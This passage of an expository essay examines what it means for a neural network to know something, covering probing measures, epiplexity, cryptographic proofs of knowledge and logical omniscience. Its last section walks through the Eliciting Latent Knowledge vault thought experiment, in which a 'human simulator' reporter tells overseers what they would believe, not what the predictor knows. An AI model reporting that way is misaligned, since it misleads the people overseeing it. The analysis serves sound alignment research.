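R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its functions can fit pure noise on n examples. With a million examples, B = 10 bits and 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.05 bits. R typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as well, so quadrupling the data halves the bound.

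This bound tells us how many examples are needed, assuming that someone has found the best-fitting functions in V. Gradient descent can be expected to come close to them for linear families, but for large neural networks nobody can usually check whether it has. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use a language model with eight billion weights as their family and note that training is not guaranteed to find its best member.

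Their results also show how much the choice of observer can matter. They measured how much the text of product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, helps predict whether an AI agent would select the product. After the release of ChatGPT, the information that the language model could use rose by 0.143 bits, while the information that human participants in a study could use changed little or not at all.

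A low score with one family therefore doesn't show that information is absent. Xu and colleagues examined features trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one family of neural networks. On three standard datasets, other families could usually extract more information about the attribute than the family it had been hidden from.

### What a layer adds to the word itself

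Subtracting a baseline can underestimate the information in a layer. Suppose a layer records the part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "blind", and discards it for all others. Since most words aren't ambiguous, a probe on this layer would do worse than a probe given only the word. The subtraction would then give a negative number, even though the layer holds exactly the part of the answer that depends on context.

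Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B, here the network's input layer, which represents each word without its context, together with a row of zeros. The other receives B together with the activations R. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

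The activations then need to supply only what the baseline lacks. In the XOR example, with C and K as the baseline and a linear family, the layer that computes u and v adds 1 bit, while a layer that copies C and K adds nothing.

They applied the method to RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, using linear probes and a set of 17 part-of-speech tags. A probe on the input layer left 0.336 bits of uncertainty about the tag. The uncertainty fell to 0.117 bits at layer 4 but rose to 0.161 by layer 12, as if the network were losing grammatical information. When the probe also received the input layer, the uncertainty was 0.109 bits at layer 4 and 0.116 at layer 12, so most of the apparent loss was information that the word itself supplies. Adding the input layer also reduced the differences between layers for labels of grammatical relations, but it left the pattern unchanged for names and sentiment.

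The method is also relevant to the disagreement about ELMo's two layers. Plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The word-identity shortcut that Hewitt and Liang suspected thus explains about half of the gap, but the first layer still scores higher, whereas selectivity ranked the second layer higher.

Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which family is correct. They treat V as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property, and they leave the choice of V to reasons outside the theory. They add that, because training a probe only approximates the infimum, they are "not concerned with sample efficiency". A function therefore counts equally no matter how many examples it would take to learn.

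### The network's own parts as the family

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose a reason for choosing one family of probes over another. A probe meant to measure what a component of the network could extract from its input should have the same form as that component. For the final layer of a language model, this gives a linear probe, because that layer computes weighted sums and turns them into probabilities.

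They applied the principle to attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from several words. A head takes the activations of two words, multiplies each by a matrix of weights, and compares the results to determine how strongly one word draws on the other. The probe does the same with newly trained matrices to predict the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. The probability of a tree is the product of the strengths of its links, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible trees.

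English sentences carried an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits, or 90%, from BERT's best layer. It extracted 82% from RoBERTa and 89% from ALBERT, two related models. An untrained network of the same design did not show this pattern, and the contrast also held in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. A more restricted probe, which used the same matrix for both words, could extract only 23 bits from the English sentences. Earlier work with probes of this kind had therefore probably underestimated how much a head could extract.

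The principle makes the choice of V much less arbitrary, but it still counts anything a component could do under some setting of its weights. When the researchers used BERT's actual weights, no single attention head produced anything that closely resembled a syntax tree, though the heads might produce one together. Pimentel and colleagues say that their figure is an upper bound on the information the component extracts, and that they don't know how close the component comes to that bound.

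### A new key for every message

Encryption is also a good test of the repair. If a network copies ciphertexts into its activations but has never had a key, a satisfactory definition should not count it as knowing the contents of the messages.

If the sender draws a new key for each message and withholds it, V-information gives this answer. Mutual information gives the same answer for the one-bit order, because C alone is a fair coin toss whatever the order was. The two measures differ when the key is shorter than the message. If a 128-bit key encrypts a page of English, almost certainly only one of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys turns the ciphertext into readable text. The ciphertext alone then determines the message, and an unrestricted probe can find it by trying every key. A small function cannot try every key, and storing one in it in advance does not help because the next message will have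 a different key. If the cipher is secure, the activations have almost no usable information about the message beyond properties such as its length.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, prove a result of this kind for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string of random-looking bits. If a generator turns 128 random bits into a million, the output has only 128 bits of Shannon entropy. But by the theorem, the output's entropy is close to its full length for observers limited to polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). These numbers are only an illustration, because the theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer.

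They also ran a small experiment in which a language model had to work out hidden bits. A simple rule updated a row of 32 random bits four times, setting each bit according to its current value and those of its two neighbours. The model saw the starting row with h bits missing and had to predict the final row. The computation it needed to reach the lowest possible loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model had to consider all 2ʰ ways of filling in the missing bits.

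### The same key every time

Now suppose the sender uses one key, k*, for all her messages. The decryption procedure D(C,k*) is then a function of the ciphertext C alone. For a standard cipher, a circuit of some tens of thousands of logic gates can compute it, with the key wired in as constants. If V includes circuits of this size, it includes this one, which recovers every message. The V-information from the activations to the message is therefore H(M), the maximum possible.

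So under this definition, the network now knows the content of every message. Yet it still copies ciphertexts and has no key, and only the sender's habit has changed. This problem of the built-in key arises because the infimum selects the best function in V after the sender has fixed her key, regardless of how anyone would find that function.

Shrinking V helps with some ciphers but not others. A linear family cannot decrypt a modern cipher, so under that family the copier would not count as knowing the messages. But if the commander uses XOR and the key is always 1, then M = 1 − C, which is linear. If she encrypts every thousand-bit message by XOR with the same thousand-bit key, each message bit is either the matching ciphertext bit or its opposite, and a linear probe can store the whole key in the signs of its weights.

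### Why a trained probe would miss the key

In practice, a researcher who trained a probe on ciphertexts from a modern cipher would not find the circuit that contains k*, even though a modest dataset is enough to determine the key. Suppose each example is labeled with a single bit, such as whether the message orders an attack. With fewer than 128 examples, many keys would typically fit them all. With 150, the chance that even one wrong key fits is about one in four million (2¹²⁸ divided by 2¹⁵⁰).

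Trying every possible key would take more than ten trillion years, even at a billion billion keys per second. Gradient descent doesn't speed up the search for the right key, because it improves a probe in small steps, and a key with one wrong bit produces gibberish just as a completely wrong key does. Learning to decrypt from matched ciphertexts and messages would be a known-plaintext attack, which modern ciphers are designed to withstand.

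The experiment would therefore report almost no usable information, although V-information is at its maximum. The estimation guarantee does not prevent this, because it assumes someone has found the best-fitting function. The experiment's answer is wrong by the definition, but it is the sensible one. This suggests limiting how a probe is learned as well as how long it takes to run.

Such a limit on learning would exclude built-in keys that are hard to discover, but not those that the training labels reveal. A single known message reveals the reused XOR key, since C XOR M = K, and a linear probe could learn it from a modest number of examples. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are a weak cipher of the same kind.

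### Epiplexity and the cost of learning

Finzi and colleagues criticize V-information on just this point: it limits the time needed to make a prediction and ignores the time needed to find the predictor. Their alternative considers programs P that assign probabilities to a dataset X and finish within T steps. The best program is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. They call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data, and its expected loss the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with limited time can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. The output of a pseudorandom generator with a fresh seed has almost no epiplexity. A conditional version, which predicts one variable from another, can be applied to ciphertexts and messages.

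Taken literally, this definition does not exclude the built-in key either. The key makes the program 128 bits longer, but decrypting many messages soon makes up for the added length. The limit T applies only to running the program, not to how someone came to write it.

The limit on learning comes from how the researchers estimate these quantities. Nobody can search through all programs, so they train neural networks and treat the training run as part of the program. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to a test set of L tokens takes another 2NL. The total must stay within T. They estimate the program's length roughly as the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. A network that started without k* would have to discover it within the budget. It would fail, so its loss would hardly drop and the messages would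 count as random.

This gives the right answer for the copier, but the result now depends on the training method. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied simple update rules 48 times to rows of 64 bits and trained language models to predict the result. For rule 30, the models made no progress, even though a few lines of code can compute the answer exactly. For rule 54, a model that worked through the intermediate rows suddenly became the better choice above a certain compute budget. A probe that fails to learn may therefore have needed a different design or more computation.

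A network that does have the key is a harder case. Suppose it carries the ciphertext unchanged through its early layers and decrypts it near the end, using k* stored in its later weights. At an early layer, its activations are identical to the copier's, so any measure that depends only on those activations and V must give the two networks the same score. The message counts as usable in both networks if V includes the circuit with k*, and in neither if V is limited to what training can find.

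The difference between these networks is in their weights, so a measure that separates them at the early layer has to take the weights into account. Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity in which the program receives a fixed string, such as a trained model, that doesn't count toward its length. They don't apply it to probes, but it could work here. A program given the decrypting network's weights could copy the key from them, while a program given the copier's weights would have to supply the key itself. Having the key would then change the measure by at most about 128 bits, even if the messages ran to millions of bits.

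## Proofs of knowledge: an extractor that must run efficiently

Cryptographers needed a definition of what a machine knows long before anyone trained a probe. Suppose Alice wants to log in to a computer by proving that she has a private key without revealing it. The computer stores her public key, which usually determines the private one. A definition based on mutual information would therefore count everyone who has seen the public key as knowing the private key. Cryptographers instead say that a machine knows a secret if an efficient algorithm, called an extractor, can recover the secret by interacting with the machine.

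### Watching a machine or running it again

The idea goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), which treats knowledge as relative to computing resources. On their account, a message conveys knowledge only if the recipient could not feasibly have produced it alone. A thousand random bits contain a thousand bits of Shannon information but no knowledge, because the recipient could have produced them by tossing a coin. The factors of a 2,048-bit number add knowledge for someone who already has the number, even though they add no Shannon information.

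In an informal passage, Goldwasser and colleagues ask what it would mean for a machine to know the factors of a number m. Their machine randomly picks two primes, multiplies them to get m, erases the primes and outputs m. On the narrowest reading, the machine knew the factors if its memory contained them at some point or if it was about to output them. On a broader reading, it knew them if a second efficient program could output them by monitoring the machine's internal states. The broader reading is close to the decodability definition with an efficient probe.

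They thought that even this might be too narrow, because the machine could be able to compute the factors even if they were hard to extract from the record of its internal states. Their own definition lets the second program use the machine as well as watch it, for example by changing the contents of its memory and running it again. One of the paper's proofs relies on a program that runs a machine twice with the same coin tosses, so that both runs begin identically, but makes a different request the second time. The program then combines the two replies to calculate a number that the machine never sent.

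### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

In a protocol that Claus Schnorr designed for smart cards in 1989, two replies can reveal a secret. *What the heck is a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge, anyway* (Stinson, 2016) describes the usual setting, in which Alice's public key is a fixed number raised to some power and her private key is the exponent. Anyone can check a proposed exponent, but in a large enough system nobody has a feasible way to compute the exponent from the public key.

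Take a system small enough to work through by hand. All powers are calculated modulo p = 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The base is g = 2. Since 2¹¹ = 2,048 leaves a remainder of 1, the powers of 2 repeat every q = 11 steps, and exponents count only modulo 11. The secret is w = 7. The public value is v = 2⁷ = 128, which is 13 modulo 23. The protocol has four steps:

1. The machine picks a random number r, called a nonce, and sends the commitment t = 2ʳ. If r is 5, the commitment is 32, or 9 modulo 23.
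2. The verifier sends a random challenge e between 0 and 10.
3. The machine answers with s = r + ew, modulo 11.
4. The verifier accepts if 2ˢ equals t × vᵉ, modulo 23.

If the challenge is 3, the answer is 5 + 21 = 26, which is 4 modulo 11, and both sides of the final check equal 16. If the challenge is 8, the answer is 5 + 56 = 61, which is 6 modulo 11, and both sides equal 18.

In normal use the machine draws a new nonce every time. A single answer doesn't reveal w, because the verifier doesn't know the nonce that was added to it. But the extractor is allowed to rewind the machine. It lets the machine commit to 9 and answer the challenge 3, then resets it to the moment after the commitment and sends the challenge 8. It now has two equations with the same unknown nonce:

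4 = r + 3w

6 = r + 8w

Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates r and gives w = (4 − 6)/(3 − 8), which is 2/5 modulo 11. Dividing by 5 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The secret w is therefore 2 × 9 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

A single correct answer is much weaker evidence. An impostor who doesn't know w can bet that the challenge will be 3, choose 4 as the answer, and work backwards to the commitment that makes the check succeed, which is 2⁴/13³, or 9 modulo 23. If the challenge is 3, the transcript is 9, 3, 4, exactly as it was with the real machine. But only the real machine could also have answered a different challenge, such as 8.

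### The definition of 1992

Feige, Fiat and Shamir turned the informal idea into a formal definition in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (1987). They pointed out that many secrets are already known to exist, so a proof of their existence is uninformative. For example, every whole number has prime factors, so a machine must prove that it knows the factors of N to show anything significant. They also excluded infinitely powerful machines, because such a machine knows everything about its inputs by definition. An unrestricted probe raises the same problem, except that the observer has the unlimited power.

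One of their examples is a machine that claims to know the factors of a number. To support the claim, it returns square roots, modulo that number, of random values that the verifier sends. The verifier can't use these roots to find the factors, but a slightly modified verifier could. If the number is 8051, the modified verifier can square 10 and send 100. Modulo 8051, 100 has four square roots: 10, 3579 and their negatives. The machine can't tell which root the verifier started from, so about half the time it will return 3579 or its negative. The difference between 3579 and 10 is 3569, which shares the factor 83 with 8051. Anyone who can question the machine freely can therefore get a factor, even though the machine never outputs one.

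Feige and colleagues required successful extraction only from machines that convince the verifier with non-negligible probability, meaning at least 1/nᵃ for some fixed power a, where n is the length of the input. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) showed that this leaves a gap. A machine might succeed with probability 1/n on some inputs, 1/n² on others, 1/n³ on others, and so on without limit. Its success rate doesn't stay above 1/nᵃ for any fixed a, so the earlier definition doesn't require extraction from it, even though it succeeds too often to ignore.

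Their own definition starts from a relation, a set of pairs (x, w) in which w is a correct secret for the public value x. Let p(x) be the probability that a particular machine convinces the verifier on x. The verifier proves knowledge with knowledge error κ if it meets two conditions. The first is that some machine convinces it every time. The second is that there is a constant d and a single extractor such that, for every machine and every x that has a secret, if p(x) > κ(x) then the extractor outputs a correct secret in an expected number of steps of at most

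|x|ᵈ / (p(x) − κ(x))

where |x| is the length of x. The extractor receives x and may question the machine from any point in the conversation, as often as it likes. Each reply from the machine counts as one step, however long the machine took to compute it.

The knowledge error, κ, is roughly the probability that a machine could convince the verifier without knowing the secret. In the small example, κ is 1/11, the impostor's chance of guessing the challenge. Suppose a machine can answer 5 of the 11 challenges after any commitment, so it convinces the verifier with probability p = 5/11. The extractor needs 11/5 attempts on average to get a first correct answer. It then keeps that commitment and tries new challenges. Each has a 4/11 chance of being one of the other four that the machine can answer, so this stage takes 11/4 attempts on average, which equals 1/(p − κ). If the machine could answer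 only one challenge per commitment, p would equal κ and the second stage would never end.

Running the protocol m times in a row reduces the error to essentially κᵐ, so ten runs would lower it from 1/11 to about one in 26 billion.

The bound depends on p because of how cryptographers use these proofs. Suppose Alice will send Bob a secret only if he first convinces her that he already knows it. To show that he gains nothing from her reply, cryptographers have to show that he could have produced it himself with a feasible amount of computation. If the knowledge error is zero, he could do this by running the extractor, which takes about 1/p times a polynomial number of steps. He needs to run it only when his proof succeeds, which happens with probability p. The factors p and 1/p cancel, so the expected number of steps is polynomial however small p is.

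Bellare and Goldreich argued that it makes sense to discuss the knowledge of machines with unlimited computing power, which others had disputed. Their definition limits the extractor's own steps but not the machine's. A machine can therefore count as knowing facts that would take anyone else longer than exponential time to work out, but only if the extractor can obtain them from the machine's answers.

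Later work made the definition stricter in other ways. Halevi and Micali's *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (1998) added a guarantee that the time a machine spends on a proof is comparable to the time it would spend on an extraction. Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* limited the extractor's running time on every run, rather than on average.

### Choosing the extractor first

A program that always prints 7 is very fast, and it recovers the secret behind the public value 13 whichever machine it interacts with. If we could choose the extractor after seeing the public value, every machine would count as knowing the secret, as happened with the built-in key. Bellare and Goldreich's definition prevents this by fixing one extractor for all machines and all public values. That extractor could contain a list of some secrets, but a realistic system has far more possible public values than any program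 could list.

The other protection is that private keys are hard to compute from public values. Suppose the extractor succeeded with a machine that had no secret and computed its replies efficiently from the public value alone. The extractor and the machine together would then be an efficient method for finding private keys, which cryptographers assume does not exist. So if the extraction works, the machine must have had something equivalent to the key or done an infeasible amount of computing.

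Feige and colleagues wrote that using the same extractor for every machine distinguishes "obvious" knowledge from "accidental" knowledge. Bellare and Goldreich considered allowing a different extractor for each machine. They thought this would make little sense in practice because a machine may have private information built in, and its extractor could then contain the same information.

Fixing the extractor before the sender draws her key also separates the network that copies ciphertexts from the one that decrypts them in its later layers, although their early activations are identical. If the extractor submits a ciphertext to the decrypting network, it can read the message from the output. The copying network only returns the ciphertext, from which the extractor can't recover the message.

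If the secret is easy to find, extracting it doesn't show that the machine knows it. In the example with p = 23, an extractor could ignore the machine and try all eleven exponents. Similarly, an efficient extractor can tag parts of speech without using the network.

### Facts without a test

Schnorr's protocol has two features that most questions about neural networks lack. The algebra guarantees that correct answers to two challenges determine w, so a prover who can give both answers has enough information to compute it. The extracted value is also easy to check, since anyone can raise 2 to the seventh power and see whether the remainder is 13.

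Suppose the AI that controls a valve in a chemical plant has opened it at the right times for a year. It may have worked out the pressure in the tank, or it may have learned that the operators want the valve open on weekday mornings. Its success doesn't imply that it knows the pressure, and no calculation on its answers would show whether it does. A reporter's statement that the pressure is too high also doesn't come with an equation like 2⁷ = 13 that would let us check it. Someone with a pressure gauge could check the statement, but people want to question the network because they may not have a gauge they can trust.

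Rewinding itself is less of an obstacle, because a researcher who has a copy of a network can reset it more easily than a smart card. She can also alter its activations partway through a computation. Ordinary probing doesn't use this access, because a probe reads only one list of activations for each input. More access would help only if she had a second question whose answer could be combined with the answer to the first. Schnorr designed the protocol to give the extractor such a question. If an AI says that all is well and gives the same reply after a reset, the researcher has learned only that it is consistent.

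The definition also leaves out knowledge that a machine doesn't demonstrate. Suppose a smart card contains w but never answers a challenge. It convinces no one, so p(x) is zero and the definition doesn't apply to it. Bellare and Goldreich intended this. They wanted to capture only the knowledge that an interaction demonstrates, so they denied the extractor access to the machine's private inputs and coin tosses. Leaving out undemonstrated knowledge makes sense for a login system, which should reject anyone who doesn't prove who they are, but people use probes largely because a network's answers may not reveal what it knows.

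One could also give the extractor the network's weights and activations, which would make it more like a probe. Even then, a program may use a fact that no efficient extractor can recover from it. Failure to extract a fact is therefore not good evidence that the network doesn't know it, though success can be good evidence that it does.

### Logical omniscience

Philosophers encountered a version of the same problem in the logic of knowledge, which Jaakko Hintikka founded in 1962. In this logic, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. Anything that follows from the statement is also true in all those worlds, so the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, including every theorem of mathematics. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience. Under this definition, anyone who has seen a 2,048-bit number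 knows its factors, because they are the same in every possible world. Unrestricted decodability fails for the same reason, since it depends only on which possibilities the activations rule out.

In 1994, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a concept of algorithmic knowledge, in which each agent has an algorithm as part of its internal state. The agent knows a statement if this algorithm, applied to the statement and the agent's data, outputs "yes". A network that merely copies N has no algorithm for factoring it, so it doesn't know the factors. The definition requires the agent to do the computing that a probe would otherwise do for it. We could look up the algorithm in a hand-programmed AI system, but a researcher applying this definition to a trained neural network would first have to find its algorithms.

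Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that an account of knowledge should also consider how long the algorithm takes. His first example is the prime number 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits and was then the largest known prime. Nobody can break the record just by naming "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". Mathematicians would not say that they know this prime, even though the description fits exactly one number and a simple program is guaranteed to find it eventually.

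The clearest difference Aaronson can find is running time. An algorithm can output the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 for any exponent k in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. No one has an algorithm that provably finds the next prime with similar efficiency. If mathematicians proved Cramér's conjecture, which says that gaps between primes are never very long, checking one candidate after another would be provably efficient. The next prime would then count as known by this criterion, although nobody would have written down any of its digits.

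The same idea explains how someone can know that 43 × 37 = 1591 without knowing the prime factors of 1591, a puzzle Aaronson takes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The two facts have the same content but answer different kinds of question, and most people have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring. Aaronson suggests defining knowledge by the infinite families of questions an agent can answer efficiently, instead of by single statements.

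He raises several objections to his own suggestion. If an agent knows how to compute everything that is efficiently computable, it is hard to explain how it could learn a new algorithm. Limits on how difficulty grows with problem size also don't apply to a single fixed problem. Perfect chess on an ordinary board would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is infeasible in practice but still technically a constant.

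Another objection is that any question belongs to many families. People find it hard to decide whether 432,150 is composite if they treat it as just another large number, but very easy if they notice that it ends in 0. He concludes that we have to ask whether the agent has a fast method for some family and recognizes that the question belongs to it. Researchers also choose a family when they pick the test inputs for a probing experiment. If every composite number in the data ends in 0, a probe can identify them all from the last digit, so even a network that merely copies its input would count as knowing which numbers are composite.

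### The waterfall

Aaronson's other example answers an argument by John Searle and other philosophers that a computation has no meaning apart from an observer's interpretation of it. Suppose that n possible starting states of a waterfall, numbered from 1 to n, each lead to a different final state. For any rearrangement of these numbers, we can label the final states so that the waterfall appears to compute that rearrangement. With suitable labels, a waterfall can appear to compute chess moves. Similarly, if a network is injective, an unrestricted probe can decode any function of the input from the activations.

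Aaronson replies by imagining someone using the waterfall to play chess. They would need an efficient procedure to translate a chess position into a starting state, and another to translate the final state back into a good move. He conjectures that any such procedure would itself do all the computation needed to choose the move. One could then play equally well without the waterfall, using about the same amount of time and memory. In a proof of knowledge, by contrast, the extractor fails without the machine, because it can't find the secret from the public value alone.

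Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They call a problem hardest if a program could solve all the others with its help, but they usually restrict that program, for example by giving it only a tiny amount of working memory. Without the restriction, every problem would qualify, because an efficient program can solve all the others without help. Aaronson draws the general lesson that claiming two computations are equivalent is empty unless the method of translating between them is too weak to do either computation by itself. Usable information needs a weak family of probes for the same reason.

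## The diamond vault: a reporter attached to a predictor

There is no equation for checking the answers to most questions people want to ask an AI. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, built a thought experiment around one such question, whether a diamond is still in its vault. In it, two reporters reading the same network can give the same answer to every question people can check, but different answers about whether a thief has taken the diamond.

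An AI operates the vault, which has many sensors and moving parts that can stop a thief. The core of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record if the vault carries them out. People rate some of the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search program looks for the actions whose predicted video that model rates highest.

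Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or feed false images to the camera while the predicted video still looks perfect. But a predictor that gets such a video right has presumably represented the tampering somewhere. If a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and the screen later rips, the predictor can get the rip right only by tracking the screen. It seems natural to say the predictor knows about the screen, and to train a reporter to extract that knowledge.

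Training the reporter requires examples with correct answers, and people can supply those answers only when they can tell what happened. The simplest plan is therefore to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it also answers the hard questions honestly.

### Two ways to read the same activations

Christiano and colleagues describe what a reporter might learn by assuming that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

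One possible reporter, the direct translator, maps the predictor's variables to the human's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports where it is. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor's activations. It then reports what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the video shows | Can people tell? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
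|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | Yes | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a photograph, leaving its edge visible | The diamond and the edge of a photograph | Yes | No | No |
| A thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames | The diamond | No | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only in the last row, which people can't label correctly. If a case like it were in the training data, people would label it "yes", and training would favour the human simulator.

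Let Z(x) be whether the diamond is there and B(x) be what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. The direct translator recovers Z from the activations, and the human simulator recovers B. Under the decodability definition, the predictor therefore knows both, and the definition doesn't determine which is the predictor's own view of the diamond. Excluding infeasible probes doesn't help, because both reporters may be feasible programs.

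The definition still distinguishes the predictor from a videotape of the same scene. A tape is identical whether it shows the diamond or a perfect fake, so no probe could recover Z from it. The predictor's activations differ between the two cases, but a reporter's high score on questions that people can check doesn't show that it uses the difference.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals for solving the problem, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers respond to such differences. A human simulator can get this reward by using the remaining activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider compatible with the video, then describing that world. Its answers then vary with the activations without telling us more about the diamond.

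Better labels don't rule out a reporter that simulates a human observer either. Suppose a person runs the vault, tampers with the camera using one of a hundred possible software flaws, and labels the result truthfully. An observer who thought only of three other flaws would be fooled, so a reporter that simulates that observer would get this example wrong. But a reporter that simulates a more patient observer, who checks all hundred flaws, would get it right. AI assistants could teach people about new kinds of tampering, and the reporter could then simulate these better-informed people, but it would still fail when the predictor's understanding went beyond theirs.

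### Seven signs that the predictor knows

In an appendix on what "knowledge" means, Christiano and colleagues write that they have no formal definition. They offer a set of informal signs for judging whether an AI gave the answer A despite knowing that another answer, A′, was better. In the vault, A might be "the diamond is there" and A′ "the diamond is gone". The signs are as follows:

1. The question is unambiguously about something in the world, which they call Z. Here Z is the diamond's presence on the pedestal.
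2. The two answers are very different. "On the pedestal" and "in the thief's bag" qualify, but two slightly different estimates of the diamond's weight may not.
3. Z has observable effects that people roughly understand, such as the light that a diamond reflects into a camera.
4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases. It would also answer correctly wherever people could judge the answer, if doing so lowered its loss, the error that training minimizes.
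5. Z matters to the AI's task. The best prediction of the video depends on where the diamond is.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and this correlation is causally responsible for the AI's lower loss. For example, some activations might track the diamond's position, and the network might use them to predict the picture.
7. On the input in question, the AI's output has a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have had if A had been the better answer. The same feature is responsible for the difference.

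Requiring a causal role is the most effective repair to the decodability definition. The copying network then no longer counts as knowing the factors of its input, and the definition can separate Z from B. To predict what the camera will record, the predictor needs to track the diamond but not what a viewer would believe. If the scene included a guard who watched the video and raised the alarm when he was worried, the predictor would need to track his beliefs too. It would then know both where the diamond was and what the guard believed, which seems right.

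The word "robustly" matters because the pixels that show a diamond in the predicted video are also correlated with Z in every ordinary case, and predicting them correctly lowers the loss. They stop tracking the diamond only when someone fakes the picture. To decide whether a feature represents the diamond or only its appearance, we therefore need to know how the feature would behave in cases that may be absent from the data.

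The last sign also depends on which alternative world is compared with the actual one, and Christiano and colleagues specify only "some kind of counterfactual". Suppose the thief leaves a perfect fake. If the real diamond had been there instead, the camera would have recorded the same picture, so the prediction would have had the same loss. If the thief had left the pedestal empty, the loss would have been much higher, but "the diamond is there" would still have been the wrong answer. The test can therefore fail for a question about the diamond and succeed for a question about the fake, even though the predictor has tracked both objects.

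They don't present the signs as necessary for knowledge, and they don't know how to test for them in an arbitrary network. But they regard an example that clearly has all seven as strong evidence that the AI knew better.

### Penalizing complicated and slow reporters

Since the two reporters can give the same answers throughout training, Christiano and colleagues looked for differences in how the reporters compute those answers. Training would minimize the error in the reporter's answers plus λ times a penalty, where λ is a small number such as 0.1. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters have the same error, and training should select the one with the lower penalty.

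The penalty could be on complexity, measured for instance by the sum of the reporter's squared weights. The human simulator must contain a model of how people reason about the world. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts, which may be much shorter. But the dictionary can grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. If that model took a billion bits to describe, the simulator would become the simpler reporter once the dictionary took more than a billion.

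Christiano and colleagues work through this counterexample in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large squares, and they infer objects from how the counts change. To recognize an object, the direct translator has to store the object's full pattern of cells, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores only the rules by which objects behave, and its length grows more slowly. If everyday objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler than the translator. The predictor can remain very simple, since the same few rules apply to every cell.

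A penalty on computation time can favor the translator, because the simulator has to repeat a person's reasoning for each question, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. This penalty can also fail when the predictor is very large. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even an easy question may require the translator to read a great many of them. The simulator's running time doesn't grow with the predictor if exact reasoning in the human model is feasible.

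In general, such reasoning isn't feasible. Christiano and colleagues give the example of inferring a message from its ciphertext, which could take an AI a prohibitive amount of computation. If the training questions were hard enough, the simulator might need a lot of computation that the translator could avoid. But they doubt that encryption would provide such questions, because if the predictor hasn't decrypted the message, the translator can't answer either. They consider this counterexample weaker than the others and leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could get around it.

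Under this approach, nobody expects even an honest reporter to decipher encrypted text. The human's belief is harder to exclude because working it out may take little computation. L-knowledge, a definition from 2022, turns the two penalties into a limit on what counts as knowledge. But a limit loose enough to allow a long translation may also allow a shorter simulation of the human.

Another option is to penalize the reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator could stop as soon as the predictor had worked out where the diamond was. This penalty fails when a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and decides later whether to steal the real one. The predictor then works out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is still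 there, so the penalty favors a reporter that stops early and says the diamond is safe.

Patterns across many inputs might also reveal whether a reporter is a human simulator or a direct translator. Suppose that repeatedly reading one location in the vault's memory can corrupt the camera. The predictor assigns this a 49% chance, while people, who don't understand the mechanism, assign it 1%. Suppose also that the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond then appears safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person who saw one of these videos would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator reports each about 25% of the time. It almost never reports both, although two independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of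 the time, and reporting one doesn't make it less likely to report the other.

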